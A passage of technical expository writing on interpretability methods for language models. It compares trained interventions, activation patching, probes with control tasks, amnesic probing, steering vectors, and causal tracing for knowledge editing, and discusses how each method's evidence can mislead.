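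All the models were base models, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Most of the evidence from inside the network comes from models with at most a billion parameters. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested inside four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and got similar-looking results, but only on three grammar tasks.

Whole-state patching can also understate the host's own effect. The best context adds only one other part of the sentence, so it misses effects that need three or more parts to change together. A ratio above 1 could therefore be partly due to this underestimate.

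The experiments covered interchanges, not steering vectors. To first order, adding αv changes z by α(w·v), which grows with α and has no upper limit corresponding to λ₁. Steering also has no source state to copy in full, so the check has no direct equivalent. A loss that rewards larger effects may inflate the measured strength of a steering vector too, but the DAS figures do not show by how much.

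The check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is correct. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, so its ratio is 1 and it passes. Conversely, their residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a ratio of about 1.14, although they have independent evidence that the host writes and reads the variable along it.

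### Could the excess reveal latent structure?

An effect larger than the whole state's may still reveal something about the host. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as latent causal structure, and they have a point, because the host and the inputs fix λ₁ before training begins and the patched output does move that far. An effect of 3 T at the readout shows that the output is very sensitive to a combination of changes that the inputs do not produce by themselves.

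However, knowing how the later layers would respond to such a combination is different from knowing what the site contributes when the host reads a movie review. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call the excess an illusion or latent structure. Their check can only separate the part of the measured effect that the host produces on the tested inputs from the rest.

They also don't settle whether an ordinary input could activate the same routes. Some other review might make the last token attend to the verb as strongly as it does under the learned direction. Whole-state patching from that review could then show an effect at the verb, and the route would be part of the host's normal behaviour on at least some text. If no such input exists, the host's answers depend on the route only when someone intervenes.

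## How trained interventions compare with probes and patching

Whole-state patching gives a reference for the size of a learned effect, but researchers also use it alone to find which states matter. Probes are another alternative to trained interventions. Neither patching nor probing searches for a change that alters the output, so each provides a different kind of evidence than a trained intervention does.

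| Method | What the researcher observes | What training fits | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | States on ordinary inputs | A classifier that reads them | Information |
| Whole-state patching | Output after copying a state from another input | Nothing | Natural use |
| Ablation | Output after removing part of a state | Nothing, or a probe that picks the part | Natural use |
| Trained intervention | Output after a change chosen to alter it | The change itself | Reachability |

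A trained interchange can also support the claim about information, because it writes only values that the host computed. Whole-state patching shows that the host uses something in the copied state, but not what, since a state from the Tokyo prompt carries the country, the continent and everything else. None of these methods can show by itself that a representation is unique. A simple prompt is often a better test of what the host could already do.

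### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who trained probes faced the problem of overly powerful modules years earlier. A probe that predicts a word's part of speech from a model's states may be using information already there, or it may have learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn on its own with a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 as the real task. Each word keeps its tag wherever it appears. No rule connects words to tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

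A probe with one hidden layer, trained on the states of the early language model ELMo, scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have memorised far more of it. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

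A probe's score on the control task also depends on the states it reads, because states that identify a word help the probe memorise that word's random tag. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for a similar reason. The paper's probe got 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

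### Removing what a probe finds

Even a selective probe shows only that a model's states contain information, not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, another language model, uses what a probe can read. They trained a linear probe, removed directions from the states so that the probe no longer worked, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer, then had BERT predict words from the altered states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

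| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of the words right. It evidently didn't need the phrase boundaries at this layer, although a probe could read them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removing the property (0.085), but six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

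The result for grammatical dependency is less convincing than the fall to 7.1% suggests. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. In this experiment, BERT's input also included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for random directions, so whether the model uses a property can depend on the task.

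### Which safeguards carry over

Control tasks carry over partly to trained interventions. Instead of training a probe on random tags, a researcher can train the module to produce an arbitrary effect and check whether it succeeds as easily as it does with the intended one. Sutter and colleagues did this when they made a carry add 7 instead of 10. Success shows that the module can impose an effect the host would never produce on its own.

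Failure on a control task doesn't show that the module uses the host's normal route. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction in GPT-2 copies real information about the order of two names and sends it through a dormant direction. If the labels were random for each sentence, the MLP direction would have nothing useful to copy and would fail, so it would look selective while still violating the third premise.

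Random directions are a fair control for amnesic probing because the probes' directions are found without using the model's output. A steering vector is trained to change the output, so it will usually beat a random vector, regardless of how it produces the change. A stricter control is a second vector built in the same way for a different target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses this control, comparing each vector with the matched vector for a competing framework. As the title indicates, either vector could be used in place of the other. An effect can therefore depend on the vector's direction without being specific to the concept the vector is named after.

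Limits on capacity carry over most directly from probes to trained interventions. A smaller hidden layer restricts what a probe can learn, just as activation scaling restricts what an intervention can add. The random-host control also extends a baseline that researchers already used for probes.

### Readable properties that do not move the output

In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more recent example of a property that a probe can read but the model apparently doesn't use. They took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote each with a sympathetic and a condemning framing. They compared the pretrained Gemma 3 4B with the version also trained to follow instructions. A probe could tell the framings apart with 92.0% accuracy in the pretrained model and 96.5% in the tuned one. Switching from the condemning to the sympathetic framing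 raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" by 12.18 in the tuned model, but by only 0.04 in the pretrained one (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16).

The conclusion that the pretrained model does not use framing holds only for this yes-or-no judgment. The confidence intervals imply that the effect of framing varied between dilemmas with a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits in the pretrained model and 14 in the tuned one. It may be that hardly any feature of the story affects the pretrained model's choice between "Yes" and "No", perhaps because the model has not learned to treat the question as something to answer. The model could still use the framing to continue the story in the same tone.

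In the tuned model, ablation and steering gave very different results. Removing the four main directions in which the framings differed shrank the framing's effect on the answer by 76% at layer 20 and 99% at layer 25, while removing four random directions shrank it by at most 23%. But *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier study of Gemma 3 4B, found that steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the gap. The tuned model uses the framing, so a weak effect from steering along one direction is poor evidence that a model doesn't use a property.

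*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Gemma 2 2B often invents answers to questions about places that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe and the difference of means each perfectly separated these questions from questions about real places. Yet adding the difference of means made the model refuse less often.

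They also built a detection direction from the output matrix by contrasting cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". Its cosine with a refusal direction built in a similar way was 0.12, which they interpret as a gap between detection and control. But adding the detection direction cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. In a small test with 20 invented entities, the model refused 85% of the time with the detection direction, 80% with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it, and 60% without steering. These results suggest that two nearly perpendicular directions can have similar effects, and Galeone and colleagues agree that the cosine does not predict how well a behaviour can be steered.

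Whether a model uses a readable signal may also depend on the request. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) steered three models along a direction that tracks their own judgment on moral questions. This changed their replies to hypothetical questions, but not their replies to prompts that asked them to argue for a given side. The paper concludes that the models compute the signal in both cases but use it only in the first. However, the models already complied fully with requests to argue a side, so steering them towards compliance could not have raised it further. Steering them away from compliance would be a better test.

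### Steering without a readable answer

A direction can also steer the host without carrying any information a probe could read, for instance if the host's states never vary along it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for a related case in real models, where steering produces the right answer even though that answer can't be decoded from the unsteered states.

The experiments use function vectors. A function vector is the average difference between a model's states on prompts with worked examples of a task and its states on prompts without them. Adding the vector to the model's states on a prompt without examples makes the model do the task, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf calculated the vectors without gradient descent, but chose the layer and strength that worked best.

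Nadaf read the answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to its intermediate states. An answer counted as decodable if, at some layer, the right token was among the top ten on more than 10% of prompts. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the answer was not decodable. The reverse happened in 3. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88.0% accuracy, while the right token was in the lens's top ten on at most 5.6% of prompts.

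Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counts as a success if the capital appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens is scored only on the next token. Nadaf also applied the lens to the steered states and still recovered the capital at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token, so it must have missed many answers that the model was about to give.

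Nadaf also trained a more powerful probe with a hidden layer, and a control based on Hewitt and Liang's. The probe decoded the answers in five of the ten cases. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, it had the right token in its top ten 39.6% of the time, about 27 points more than the control. Three of the other five cases concern the colours of objects. The probe scored over 80% on these, but the control did at least as well, because there are so few colours that listing the ten most common ones is usually enough. Nadaf was therefore right not to call the colours decodable, but this result doesn't show that the states lack them. The other two cases, first letters in one model and synonyms in another, are better candidates for answers that the states lack.

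There is stronger evidence that the vectors themselves do not contain the answers. Among the 50 tokens that a function vector promoted most, the average share of correct answers was at most 3.5%, even though some of the vectors steered with over 90% accuracy. This makes sense because the same vector has to work for every country. So reading a steering vector through the output matrix may reveal little about what the vector does.

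### Directions for detecting and for steering

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the best direction for predicting a behaviour is not the best one for steering it. A probe may have learned a correlate that has no effect on the output. They also suggest that a model could represent the same concept along several directions.

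Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to each state, so that t becomes t + At₋₁, where t₋₁ is the previous token's state and A is a rotation. Toxic content in the current token lies along v, and toxic content in the previous token lies along Av. A probe trained only on examples whose final word is harmless would find Av. If the output depends three times as much on the current token's toxicity as on the previous token's, the most effective steering direction is 3v + Av. When v and Av are perpendicular, the cosine between this direction and the probe's is only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this mechanism is plausible but do not report finding it in a real model.

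*AxBench* measured detection and steering for 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. The table gives averages over two layers of each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
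| Word counts, without the host's states | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by their detection scores greatly improved detection without improving steering. But a single direction can detect and steer well if it is trained to do both. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on a combined objective, and it detected concepts about as well as the probe and steered far better than the other methods in the table.

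The detection scores are weak evidence about the host, because counting the words in the text works nearly as well. The ranking of steering methods isn't settled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to *AxBench*, reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues found that interventions based on the logit lens steered towards simple concepts better than probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. They think that probes and steering vectors learn spurious correlations, and they use successful intervention to test whether an explanation is correct. But a logit-lens intervention can raise a word's score directly through the output matrix, as the lookup table described earlier does. The test may therefore favour methods that write close to the output over methods that find what the host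 uses.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers have long hoped that knowing where a model stores a fact would tell them where to edit it. Causal tracing, a form of patching, adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer predicts the answer. It then restores the original states at one site and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared these tracing measurements with the success of edits to the same facts. After accounting for which layer was edited, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in success. That maximum came from edits that had to make the model recall the fact despite noise in the subject, the same condition that tracing creates. Tracing measures which states carry a fact in the existing model, but an edit can work anywhere that some change can override the answer.

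*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. It found a much closer match between tracing effects and editing success in one of them, LLaDA, where the two had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. The paper reports that this relationship depends on the model. The result is compatible with the 3.2% from the earlier regression because the correlation compares whole layers, while the regression measured what tracing adds for a particular fact after accounting for the layer.

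Localisation may be more useful for limiting side effects. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) edited facts about athletes at sites chosen in different ways. Edits guided by causal tracing reduced accuracy on the targeted facts to 0%, but only edits at manually chosen sites kept the loss of other abilities small. On another dataset, CounterFact, the choice of sites made little difference to general knowledge.

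### What patching can miss

Patching and ablation can also mislead, most often by making a site look unimportant. Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to the right answer's logit, and a second head adds 3 points only when the first is removed. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit by 3 points. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that the host doesn't normally use a component.

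Information stored in several places, such as two copies of the country a city belongs to, causes a similar problem. Contributions can also build up over many layers. In the tuned Gemma 3 4B, Konrad and colleagues copied the final token's state just after layer 20 from the condemning version into the sympathetic one, and this recovered 92% of the difference in judgment. Copying only what layer 20's attention had added recovered 14%, and copying only what its MLP had added recovered 22%, so most of the effect came from earlier layers.

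The result can also depend on which input is the base. Copying the state in the opposite direction recovered only 57%. Konrad and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to condemn, which helps one patch and hinders the other. A study that reported only one direction would mislead readers about how much the state matters.

### When agreement between methods counts

*Representation Without Control* argues that reading a variable from the model's states and then steering with it is a stricter test than doing either alone. The combination adds less when both methods could be wrong for the same reason. If every sympathetic story in a dataset used the first person, a probe, a difference of means and a trained vector could all capture the first person instead of sympathy. They would agree with one another, and steering might even change the model's judgment, but this wouldn't show that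 the direction represents sympathy.

Galeone and colleagues found that six detectors could all distinguish invented entities from real ones. One used only the length of the name's initial vector, before the model had computed anything, and was still 83% accurate, so the others may also partly detect unusual names. As a check, they showed that one attention head also separates obscure real entities from common ones, but obscure names tend to be unusual too.

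Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they have different weaknesses. In the study of diffusion models, causal tracing restored states, another method removed MLPs, and a third used gradients. All three identified the same tokens and layers. Self-repair could hide the effect of removing a component, but it would not explain why restoring a state recovers the answer. A confound in the prompts could still affect all three methods, so repeating the comparison on a differently constructed dataset would add more evidence than a fourth method.

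Researchers can test directly for a possible confound if they know about it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could agree with patching just by detecting each state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the effect of position and removed any other connection between states and labels. All 50 probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain the agreement.
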